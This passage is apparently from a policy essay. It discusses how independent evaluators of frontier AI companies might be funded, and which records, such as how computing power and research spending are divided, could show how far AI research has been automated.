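Evaluators paid from a fund would still depend partly on the companies. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the first tranche of money and that an independent non-profit should run the fund. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked several findings could stop paying. A legal duty to pay would be safer. Nuclear plant operators already pay for the NRC's work at their sites, although the inspectors are public employees. Funding from general taxes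 would remove the financial link to the companies, but evaluators would then depend on each year's budget.

### Could better records replace rare judgement?

A panel needs fewer rare experts if more of its work is checking numbers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies could track. Some are easy to collect because the company needs them anyway, such as the number of researchers on each team, how it divides its computing power among activities, and the share of research spending that goes on computing.

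An accountant who had never trained a model could follow the reasoning needed to interpret computing's share of research spending. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on staff and everything else, so computing takes 75%. The next year it doubles its spending on computing and leaves the rest alone, and the share rises to 86%. Agents may be doing more of the work, or the company may just have run a bigger training project. Data on how the company divided its computing power would help to settle which. If most of the extra $3 billion went on running agents inside the company, automation is the likelier explanation.

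Other measures would take more effort. Software could classify how researchers spend their days, for example writing code themselves or reviewing what an AI wrote. A company could randomly sample its agents' work and record whether anyone had reviewed it and what faults appeared later. It could also give the same research tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to mixed teams.

Experiments of this kind could replace some of the hardest judgement, which is estimating how much AI sped up the work. They would directly compare work done with and without AI, instead of relying on a poll of researchers' guesses. But the company would have to slow down some of its staff, and tasks well-defined enough for an experiment may not resemble the messy work that matters most. Mandatory records would also help with future baselines, though it is too late to collect them for the years before agents arrived.

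Companies would collect most of this information themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation if they feared government intervention. Outside organisations could check some of the figures or run the surveys. The most useful measures are often the most sensitive. How a company divides its computing power, for instance, reveals its resources and strategy. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect secrets, but a panel judging one company would need that company's own figures.

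Experts seem to want thresholds that outsiders can check, though they are less keen on expressing them as numbers. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 people rated 98 statements about thresholds in general. They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, with an average rating of 1.56 on a scale from −2 to 2, and almost as strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them. When asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as numerical ranges, 32% neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey took place in autumn 2024, so it may not reflect what people think now that agents do much of the work.

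Agreeing on measures in advance could also make conflicts of interest less harmful. An expert who helps to define "twice the normal rate" two years before any case doesn't know which companies will be close to that threshold, so a shareholder could help write the definition with less risk than if they helped decide a case. The panel could then consist mostly of statisticians and auditors, with two or three people who know how frontier research works.

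Dropping those two or three would be unwise. Most of the 14 measures record automation that has already happened, so they may give little warning. Chan and colleagues also describe a company that has automated nearly all its research but still needs people for one task, such as choosing the direction. Its figures would show a great deal of automation and perhaps little acceleration. Once AI learned that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the figures hardly moved, and someone on the panel would have to understand the work well enough to notice.
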